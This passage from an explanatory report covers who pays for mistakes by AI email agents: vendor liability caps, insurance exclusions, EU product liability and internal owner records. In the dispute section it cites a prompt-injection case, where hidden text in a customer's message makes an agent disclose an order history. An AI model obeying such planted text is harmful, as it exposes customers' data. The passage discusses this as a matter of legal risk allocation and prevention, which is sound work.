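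A vendor that rents its model has another reason to refuse. Suppose the vendor has 200 customers like the retailer, which together pay it $4.8 million a year, and it pays a model developer $1 million a year. If a bad model update costs each customer $180,000, they lose $36 million altogether. If the developer's liability is capped at 12 months of fees, the vendor can recover at most $1 million of that. Covering its customers' losses in full would bankrupt the vendor, and the customers would then recover very little. Even with a cap of $24,000 per customer, the vendor could owe $4.8 million, its whole revenue for the year.

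Loyal Agents notes that an agent vendor can choose to accept duties to its customers that the model provider doesn't accept. The vendor is then acting partly as an insurer, so the deployer should ask whether the vendor has the money to pay.

### Who could have prevented the mistake

The vendor argues that the deployer should bear losses because the vendor can't see how each customer sets up and uses its product. The retailer pays the equivalent of 20 cents an email, which doesn't cover the cost of checking the retailer's documents.

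The deployer answers that it can't inspect or repair the model, and often can't refuse an update. A vendor with 200 customers is also more likely to notice a recurring fault. National Law Review similarly objects that Meta's clause makes the customer bear the consequences even though the customer can see the least of how the model works.

Each argument is right about some errors, since some are cheaper for the deployer to prevent and others are cheaper for the vendor. But a contract that divides losses on that basis needs a method for finding the cause of each error.

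Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that disputes over customers' claims will depend on which safeguards the developer built or should have built, how far the deployer modified the agent, and what instructions the deployer gave it. Disputes over prompt injection will be especially hard to settle. If hidden text in a customer's message makes the agent disclose an order history, the deployer can argue that the developer should have blocked the attack, and the developer can respond that the deployer shouldn't have given an agent that reads strangers' messages access to order histories.

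A deployer may also try to avoid the cap by proving gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Mayer Brown's example is an agent told to buy ten chairs that instead buys one chair 1,000 times. Whether this works depends on the contract and its governing law. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and has no written exception for gross negligence, but it applies only as far as the law allows.

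### What a deployer can negotiate

Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to negotiate higher liability caps, wider indemnities and audit rights if they are spending a lot or buying a custom-built agent. This may be impossible for off-the-shelf products, although the firm expects vendors to offer better terms as adoption grows, as sellers of online software did.

The best compromise is probably a higher liability cap for actions outside agreed limits. The retailer's contract could state that the product will send an order history only to the address on the order, and that the vendor will pay up to ten times the annual fee if it doesn't. Swapping the recipients would break that promise, and the $240,000 cap would cover the whole $180,000 loss, provided the contract also made clear that such losses were recoverable. If the agent sent a wrong warranty answer to the right customer, the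 ordinary cap would still apply.

A promise about the address limit protects the deployer most against the errors it is least able to prevent. A vendor can also accept this promise more easily than a promise of accuracy, because the vendor's own code enforces the limit. The vendor can test that code before each release, and keeping the promise doesn't depend on how a rented model behaves.

Other terms can also help:

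- The vendor covers outside claims caused by its own code, but not those caused by the deployer's documents or instructions.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model.
- The vendor keeps logs for a year and hands them over within a day of a serious incident.
- The vendor carries enough insurance to pay a claim up to the higher cap.

The logs may help a deployer more than a higher liability cap would, because it may recover nothing if it can't show what went wrong. The deployer also needs the logs quickly if it has 72 hours to report a data breach. Mayer Brown expects customers to argue that a vendor breaches its duty of good faith if it downgrades an agent's model, even where the contract doesn't mention updates, and the notice term would settle that argument.

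A retailer that pays $24,000 a year may get none of these terms. It can still limit what the agent can send, as Clifford Chance advises companies with weak contracts to do.

### Claims outside the contract

The contract between a retailer and its vendor doesn't bind the people who receive the emails, and they may be able to sue the vendor directly. Dickinson Wright reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied AI hiring software to employers. If recipients can recover from the vendor, the retailer may have less to pay, unless it has promised to indemnify the vendor.

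The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets some people claim compensation from a manufacturer they have no contract with. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape this liability.

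The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data was used for any professional purpose. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy by itself.

Suppose the agent tells a customer in France to clean her grinder while it is plugged in, and she cuts her hand. She might have a claim against the agent's maker if she can show that the software was defective. Anyone who legally takes over her claim, such as an insurer that has paid her, can also bring it. The retailer can't use the directive to recover the $180,000, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The deletion of PocketOS's booking data would also fall outside the directive, because the company used that data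 for business.

The directive protects individuals who have no realistic chance to negotiate with a manufacturer, and leaves businesses to divide financial losses through contracts and insurance. American law usually makes a similar distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Dickinson Wright cites, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company go ahead, but courts generally don't let a business use such claims to recover a purely financial loss.

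### Which insurance might pay

Whether a policy responds depends on what the email did.

| Policy | Wrong send it might cover | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An order history sent to a stranger | Some policies require an attack or a security failure |
| Professional indemnity, also called errors and omissions | Wrong advice that costs a client money | It may cover only professional services, and many retailers don't buy it |
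| General liability | Defamation, or an injury caused by bad safety advice | It doesn't usually cover purely financial loss |
| Directors' and officers' | A claim that managers failed to supervise the agent | It doesn't cover the customer's claim against the company |

An ordinary policy is unlikely to pay for the $89 refund. Insurers tend to treat keeping a promise to a customer as a cost of doing business, and many policies exclude debts that arise only from a contract. The refund is also far too small to exceed the retention, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $50,000 retention, it would take 562 wrong refunds from a single cause to reach that amount.

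For the swapped recipients, the retailer would naturally start with its cyber policy. How the policy groups claims could matter more than its overall limit. The loss averages $300 for each of the 600 customers. If the policy treats them as one event with one $50,000 retention, the insurer may pay most of the loss. If it treats each customer's claim separately, each with its own retention, the insurer pays nothing.

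The retailer also has to follow the policy's rules on notice and settlement. Many liability policies require the insurer's consent before the company admits fault or agrees to pay anyone. A manager who promises all 600 customers compensation on Monday and calls the insurer on Thursday may have weakened the retailer's claim.

### AI exclusions and AI cover

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they neither expressly cover AI errors nor exclude them. The insurance industry calls this "silent" cover. A company may have a good claim under such a policy, but it can't be certain until a loss happens.

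Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions available for general liability policies. One version excludes injury, property damage and advertising-related claims that arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only the advertising-related claims, which include defamation. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, aimed at almost any use of AI, for professional, directors' and similar policies. Insurers choose whether to add such wording, so a company has to reread its policy at each renewal.

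An AI exclusion may still apply when a person approves the email. In the approval tier, a reviewer releases the email but the agent wrote it, so the claim could still arise from the use of AI. An insurer might make the same argument even if an employee copied the agent's draft into a mail program. A company that adds reviewers to satisfy its insurer should first ask whether the exclusion exempts reviewed work.

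Insurers worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, and each year each one has a 2% chance of a loss that costs the insurer $106,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 20 claims a year, costing $2.12 million, and would rarely see more than 30. But if 600 of the deployers use the same model and a bad update causes a loss at every one, the insurer owes $63.6 million. A vendor with hundreds of customers has the same problem, so neither vendors nor insurers are eager to take the risk.

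Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, mainly by backing guarantees that vendors give their customers. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses and insures AI systems, began offering a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policy was designed to pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it.

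In the retailer's trial, the agent got 3% of its warranty answers wrong. If it keeps making mistakes at that rate after the retailer buys such a policy, the insurer may owe nothing, even for an expensive mistake, because the agent's performance hasn't deteriorated. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the retailer has a much better claim. The retailer needs the records of its draft-only trial to prove the original rate, and regular samples of later emails to show when the rate changed.

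Insurers can attach other conditions. AIUC, an American company that launched in 2025, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for AI agents. A policy may also require the policyholder to keep logs, report changes of model, or have a person approve certain actions. If the retailer tells its insurer that a reviewer approves every warranty answer, then lets the agent send those answers on its own without telling the insurer, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. Whoever approves such a change should check what the company told its insurer.

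### What the retailer has left to pay

The table shows how the $180,000 could be divided if one $50,000 retention applies, the policy limit is higher than the loss, and the policy covers all of the retailer's costs.

| Vendor's cap | Does the policy cover AI errors? | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | Yes | $24,000 | $106,000 | $50,000 |
| $24,000 | No | $24,000 | $0 | $156,000 |
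| $1,000, for a beta service | No | $1,000 | $0 | $179,000 |
| $72,000, or three years' fees | Yes | $72,000 | $58,000 | $50,000 |
| $72,000, or three years' fees | No | $72,000 | $0 | $108,000 |

The insurer might instead pay $130,000 first, then take over the retailer's claim against the vendor and keep the $24,000 it recovers. The retailer would still be $50,000 out of pocket.

Tripling the vendor's cap saves the retailer $48,000 on this loss if its insurance policy excludes AI. If the policy covers AI errors, the insurer gets that saving instead. A deployer should therefore read its insurance policy before negotiating with the vendor, because its coverage determines whether a higher cap is worth paying for.

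Whether insurance is worth buying also depends on the premium. If a loss like this happened once in 20 years, a policy that paid $106,000 each time would return an average of $5,300 a year. An annual premium of $9,000 would be more than the policy paid back for this kind of loss, but it could still make sense for a company that couldn't survive a $156,000 bill. A company that could easily pay it might do better to spend the $9,000 on 225 hours of a reviewer's time, or on code that checks the recipient at the moment of sending.

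## Who answers for the error inside the company

The retailer pays whatever the vendor and the insurer don't, and the money comes from the budget of someone who may have had no say in letting the agent send emails alone. One explanation for why tier schemes fail is that companies sort their emails, test their agents and hire reviewers, but never decide who is responsible for the remaining errors.

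### Who gains and who pays

Suppose the retailer lets its agent send refund emails under $100 without review. It sends about 1,000 of these a month, so it saves $1,000 in review costs. If 0.5% of them are wrong, it gives away five refunds of $89, or $445. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors would have stopped three of the five, so dropping review adds $267 to the month's losses and leaves the company $733 better off overall.

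The saving and the added cost fall to different people. The head of customer service gets the $1,000 saving because the reviewer works for him, while the extra $267 in refunds comes out of the finance director's budget. The engineer who wrote the 30-day check isn't affected by either amount, but has to explain what happened when the check fails. The reviewer may get more interesting work or lose her job.

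If only the finance director can authorise unreviewed sending, she has no reason to agree, because her department would only lose money. If the head of customer service can authorise it alone, he has a reason to agree too often, because his department would save the cost of review while finance bore the losses. The retailer sends about 400 warranty answers a month, and the agent gets 3% of them wrong. Suppose each wrong answer costs the company $300. Reviewing all 400 costs customer service $400 but saves finance $2,160.

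Managers also have their own careers to consider. Nobody is likely to promote a manager for saving $733 a month, but colleagues may remember her for years if one of the agent's emails ends up in a newspaper. If she leaves the agent's permissions as they are, she takes no visible risk.

### Two ways to avoid a signature

A company in this position may leave its agent in the recommend-only tier without ever deciding to, because nobody asks for it to be promoted. The trial ends with good results, the team requests another month of data, and employees keep copying refund emails by hand. No report counts the time they spend as a result of keeping the agent in that tier.

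Managers who want faster replies can also avoid signing for autonomous sending by keeping the approval tier and letting the queue grow. A reviewer still officially checks every email, but she may have only 23 seconds for each one. Even if she catches 60% of the errors, as the retailer hopes, she releases 40 wrong emails a month, each logged under her name. The company can then blame her for any of them, although it chose a process that was bound to produce about that many.

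### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more than office politics, because nobody may deserve the blame for what certain machines do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

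Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing her meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. He considers it unrealistic to stop using these machines.

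Most email agents don't learn this way, because the underlying model usually stays the same until the vendor updates it. But the retailer still can't predict what the agent will write in a particular email, so a similar argument applies.

One reply is that a manager can control a risk without predicting each error. The retailer doesn't know which refund email will be wrong, but its trial showed that the error rate is probably no higher than 0.6%. It also chose the $100 limit and the template. A manager who allows unreviewed sending on that basis knows the relevant facts and has a choice, which is what Matthias requires. In a footnote, he similarly concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. On this view, responsibility for the agent's errors exists, but the company hasn't assigned it to anyone.

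This reply is more convincing about costs than about blame. If a careful manager runs a good trial and the agent then makes a mistake nobody foresaw, she may not deserve blame, but she can still have a duty to explain what happened, put it right and pay for it from her budget. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility largely together, which makes the gap look wider than it is for a company that mainly needs to know who has these duties.

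### The moral crumple zone

Companies may also blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator nearest an automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made mistakes. But no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

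The retailer would put its reviewer in much the same position if the approval screen showed her the refund email but not the order date. Elish illustrated her idea with well-known disasters and didn't measure how common the problem is. A mistaken $89 refund is unlikely to make the news, and a sensible supervisor may let it go. The reviewer is at greater risk of being blamed after a serious disclosure, when senior managers want to know quickly who approved the email.

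### What changes when the agent sends alone

When an agent sends email on its own, nobody reviews each message first, so responsibility has to move to whoever authorised the agent's limits. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at ExxonMobil's level A4, where nobody approves individual steps, to come mostly from errors in design or specification.

Suppose a clerical error makes a customer's 50-day-old order look 20 days old. In the approval tier, the reviewer's manager would ask her whether she checked the date. In the autonomous tier, the manager would have to ask who decided that the order record was reliable enough to use without human review. It might have been a manager who approved the agent's promotion to that tier months ago, or nobody, if an engineer just changed a setting.

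The person a company names to answer for an agent's email errors needs enough authority to prevent them. If the company makes a junior product manager the "owner" of refund emails but doesn't let her change the limits or stop the agent, she will take the blame for errors she had no power to prevent.

### What the Sinch survey measured

The most widely reported figures on failed agents come from a survey of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of the respondents' organisations had agents communicating with customers, and 74% of those organisations had shut one down or rolled it back. Among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, 81% had done so. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, email and chatbots were the most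 common uses, each found at more than six in ten organisations.

In *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), Sinch asked whether an agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", so a company that withdrew one agent for an afternoon counts the same as one that abandoned the whole project. The most common cause was exposure of customer data, at 31%, followed by false statements or risk to the brand at 22% and a lack of auditability at 16%.

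Sinch thinks the 81% rollback rate probably reflects better monitoring, because companies with mature guardrails notice failures that others miss. Its chief product officer also argues that mature teams would roll back less if governance were the solution. But if better monitoring helps companies find more failures, a higher rollback rate can't show that governance fails to prevent them.

A simpler explanation is that companies with mature guardrails may run more agents. Suppose each agent has a 28.6% chance of being withdrawn at some point, independently of the others. A company with four agents would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with five would have an 81% chance, so one extra agent would account for the whole difference. Some companies may also have improved their guardrails because of a rollback.

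Sinch has a commercial interest in the results because it sells communications infrastructure, which it concludes is the real problem. It also reports that 91% of companies that had rolled back an agent had evaluated or were evaluating a new provider. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But the same survey found that confident companies had rolled back agents about as often as other companies, so confidence is a poor measure of success.

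The published results don't cover who authorised the agents or who paid for their mistakes, so none of this shows that tier schemes fail because nobody owns the errors. A rollback may even be a sign that ownership works, if someone used their authority to stop a faulty agent. The closest evidence is that 77% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders. Managers who authorise agents may therefore know less than engineers about the agents' failures, although engineers may also count small technical rollbacks that managers wouldn't.

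### Companies that describe working tiers

First-hand accounts give more detail, but companies have little reason to write publicly about a scheme that stalled. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) collected several case studies in its guidance for companies that use agents.

The clearest success example in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Dayos, which sells business automation software and uses its own agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%. A designated reviewer audits a sample of the automated cases every two weeks.

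Dayos shows that a tier scheme can get past the recommend-only stage, at least under two favourable conditions that customer email lacks. Its users are colleagues, who confirm or reject each proposed solution before the agent closes the request, and the company can reverse every automated action.

Companies are more careful when agents deal with outsiders. Stability Solutions, which builds data-verification software, runs 26 agents around the clock inside the company. Employees check incoming messages before they reach the first agent it opened to the public. The company expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

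Other accounts suggest that an agent can stay in a lower tier for reasons unrelated to ownership. The drug company MSD divides its agents into five levels and won't enable the higher ones until software can enforce its policies while the agents run. Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil had run an approval process for AI projects for two years before it added levels for agents. The process included risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard. It had worked well for older kinds of AI, but they found that it needed updating for agents.

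These companies describe their own schemes, and none compares results with and without a named owner. The incentives make it plausible that poor ownership stalls some schemes, but missing software and real doubts about the agent can stall them too. Assigning an owner is still worthwhile, mainly because it takes little effort.

### Assigning the error

The company should name one person to answer for errors in each class of email. That person should run the unit that gains from faster sending, since they can weigh the savings against the losses. For refund emails, this is the head of customer service. A committee is a poor substitute because each member can assume somebody else read the test results.

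The owner signs the promotion after seeing the evidence from the trial. The signature should expire after six months, so that nobody inherits a decision made by a manager who has left. The owner should also have to sign if he keeps a class under review after it has passed its tests, so that he can't avoid the decision by doing nothing. He may have good reasons for keeping the review, but he should write down what it costs, which for refunds is about $733 a month.

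An error budget sets how much loss a class of email may cause before those emails need approval again. Software engineers use the term for the amount of failure they will tolerate in a service before they stop releasing new features. For refunds, review pays for itself once the error rate reaches about 1.9%, or $1 ÷ (0.6 × $89). The retailer could set the budget at 1% to leave a margin. That allows 30 wrong refunds, or $2,670 in losses, across a quarter's 3,000 emails.

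Finance should charge the losses to customer service, which gets the savings. Finance should also check for errors itself, because it can't rely on overpaid customers to report them, and customer service would have a reason to overlook them. If it checks 100 refund emails a month at random, each error it finds represents about ten among all the refund emails, so it charges customer service $890 for each one found. Four errors in a quarter's sample would exceed the budget. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would exceed it in about 7% of quarters, and one with a 2% error rate in about 85%.

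The charge has to apply in every tier. If customer service paid for errors only when the agent sent emails alone, it could shift the cost of errors to someone else's budget by returning to review. It would do so once the error rate passed 1.1%, even though review isn't worth its cost until the rate reaches 1.9%.

The company should cover rare, large losses from a separate central fund. If the insurance policy has a $50,000 retention, one bad weekend could cost customer service more than four years of savings on refund review, and no sensible manager would accept that risk. The finance director should countersign any promotion that adds to it.

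Reviewers need protection too. If a reviewer follows the procedure and still misses an error, the company should record the miss but not punish her for it. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to report mistakes that others can learn from. A reviewer who ticks "approve" on 50 drafts without opening them hasn't followed the procedure. But if the company gives her 476 drafts a day, it should examine her workload before it considers blaming her.

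The law may eventually require this in some places. In February 2026, New South Wales passed amendments that extend an employer's safety duty to software that allocates or monitors work. According to Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), the extended duty was not yet in force in June. It could well cover an approval queue that hands out drafts and times each decision.

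Finally, anyone who sees the agent go wrong should be able to stop it without asking permission. A false alarm that puts refunds under review for a day costs about $36, while a real fault left running that long can cost almost $5,000. People will hesitate if they expect a reprimand for a false alarm, so the company should thank whoever stops the agent, even when nothing was wrong.

### A completed record for refund emails

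The retailer can put all this on one page. The names here are invented, like the company.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class of email | Refund confirmations under $100, for orders placed within 30 days |
| Tier | Autonomous, for six months from signature |
| Owner | Martin Hale, head of customer service |
| Deputy | Priya Nair, customer service manager |
| Evidence | 500 drafts without an error; no serious error in the constructed cases; every forbidden send blocked in the dry run |
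| Limits | Fixed template; address on the order only; one refund per order; 50 a day |
| Who maintains the limits | Joan Reyes, payments engineer; changes need the owner's consent |
| Expected saving | $1,000 of review a month |
| Error budget | $2,670 a quarter, charged to customer service |
| Who counts errors | Finance, from 100 emails a month chosen at random |
| Losses outside the budget | Disclosures and any insurance retention, paid from the central fund |
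| Who may stop sending | Any reviewer, the engineer on duty, the owner or the deputy |
| What returns the class to approval | Three errors in a month's sample, an overspent budget, one disclosure to a stranger, or a new model that hasn't passed its retest |
| Signed | Martin Hale; countersigned by the finance director |

If a wrong refund goes out on a Saturday, an employee can check the record to see whom to phone and who can stop the agent. The record also protects Hale if the order data turns out to be wrong, because he can show what he knew when he signed and which limits he relied on. He still has to explain the error and absorb the $89.

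The retailer needs a record for each class of email that the agent may send alone. It can write most of these records from the trial results in an hour or two each.

### How Singapore's framework compares

Singapore's government launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. IMDA updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

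The framework suggests that leaders set the permitted uses and the procedures for escalating problems, product teams test and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. The consulting firm PwC comes closer to the retailer's record, with a "use case owner" for a system that drafts internal reports. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. Specialists review every draft before anyone relies on it, so the PwC example doesn't show whether this kind of ownership works for an agent that acts alone.

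The retailer's record is stricter about names than IMDA's framework, which recommends linking each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Naming a department is enough for an audit, but it doesn't give staff a person to call on a Saturday. The record also covers money, which isn't among the framework's examples of what each team should do.

The framework is more cautious than the retailer about sending email. It gives email to outside parties as an example of an action that is hard to reverse, and lists sending communications among the actions that may need human approval. It also says that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. The retailer could follow the framework and still send refund emails without review, but it would need to explain why its limits make approval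 unnecessary, an explanation the signed record provides.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's work and how long they take to decide, since few changes or short review times may mean they are approving without reading. These figures help find an overloaded queue, but planted errors are a fairer test of an individual reviewer.

### What directors have to oversee

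A board has to know that someone is managing the risk, though it doesn't need to approve refund emails itself. Astris Law, an Australian firm, argues that overseeing agents is part of a director's duties, and that directors who don't understand what an agent can do or commit the company to are as exposed as those who neglect any other serious risk. The firm cites no case in which a court applied this duty to AI. Its main example is an A$44.7 million penalty against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose ranking algorithm favoured the booking sites that paid it most, and the court imposed that penalty on the company.

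American law makes it hard to hold directors personally liable. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, the *Caremark* decision (1996) established that directors can breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no process for monitoring food safety. Delaware courts have dismissed similar claims over data breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds.

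A director is therefore very unlikely to be liable for a few wrong refunds, and probably not for 600 misdirected order histories either, if the board had a reasonable reporting system and acted on what it learned. The retailer's board could meet that standard with a quarterly list of every class of email the agent sends alone, with its owner, any overspent budget and any disclosure. The list should also include agents that nobody has signed for, since Astris Law warns that companies often start using agents before the board knows about them. Finance should compile it, because customer service has the most to gain from a clean report.
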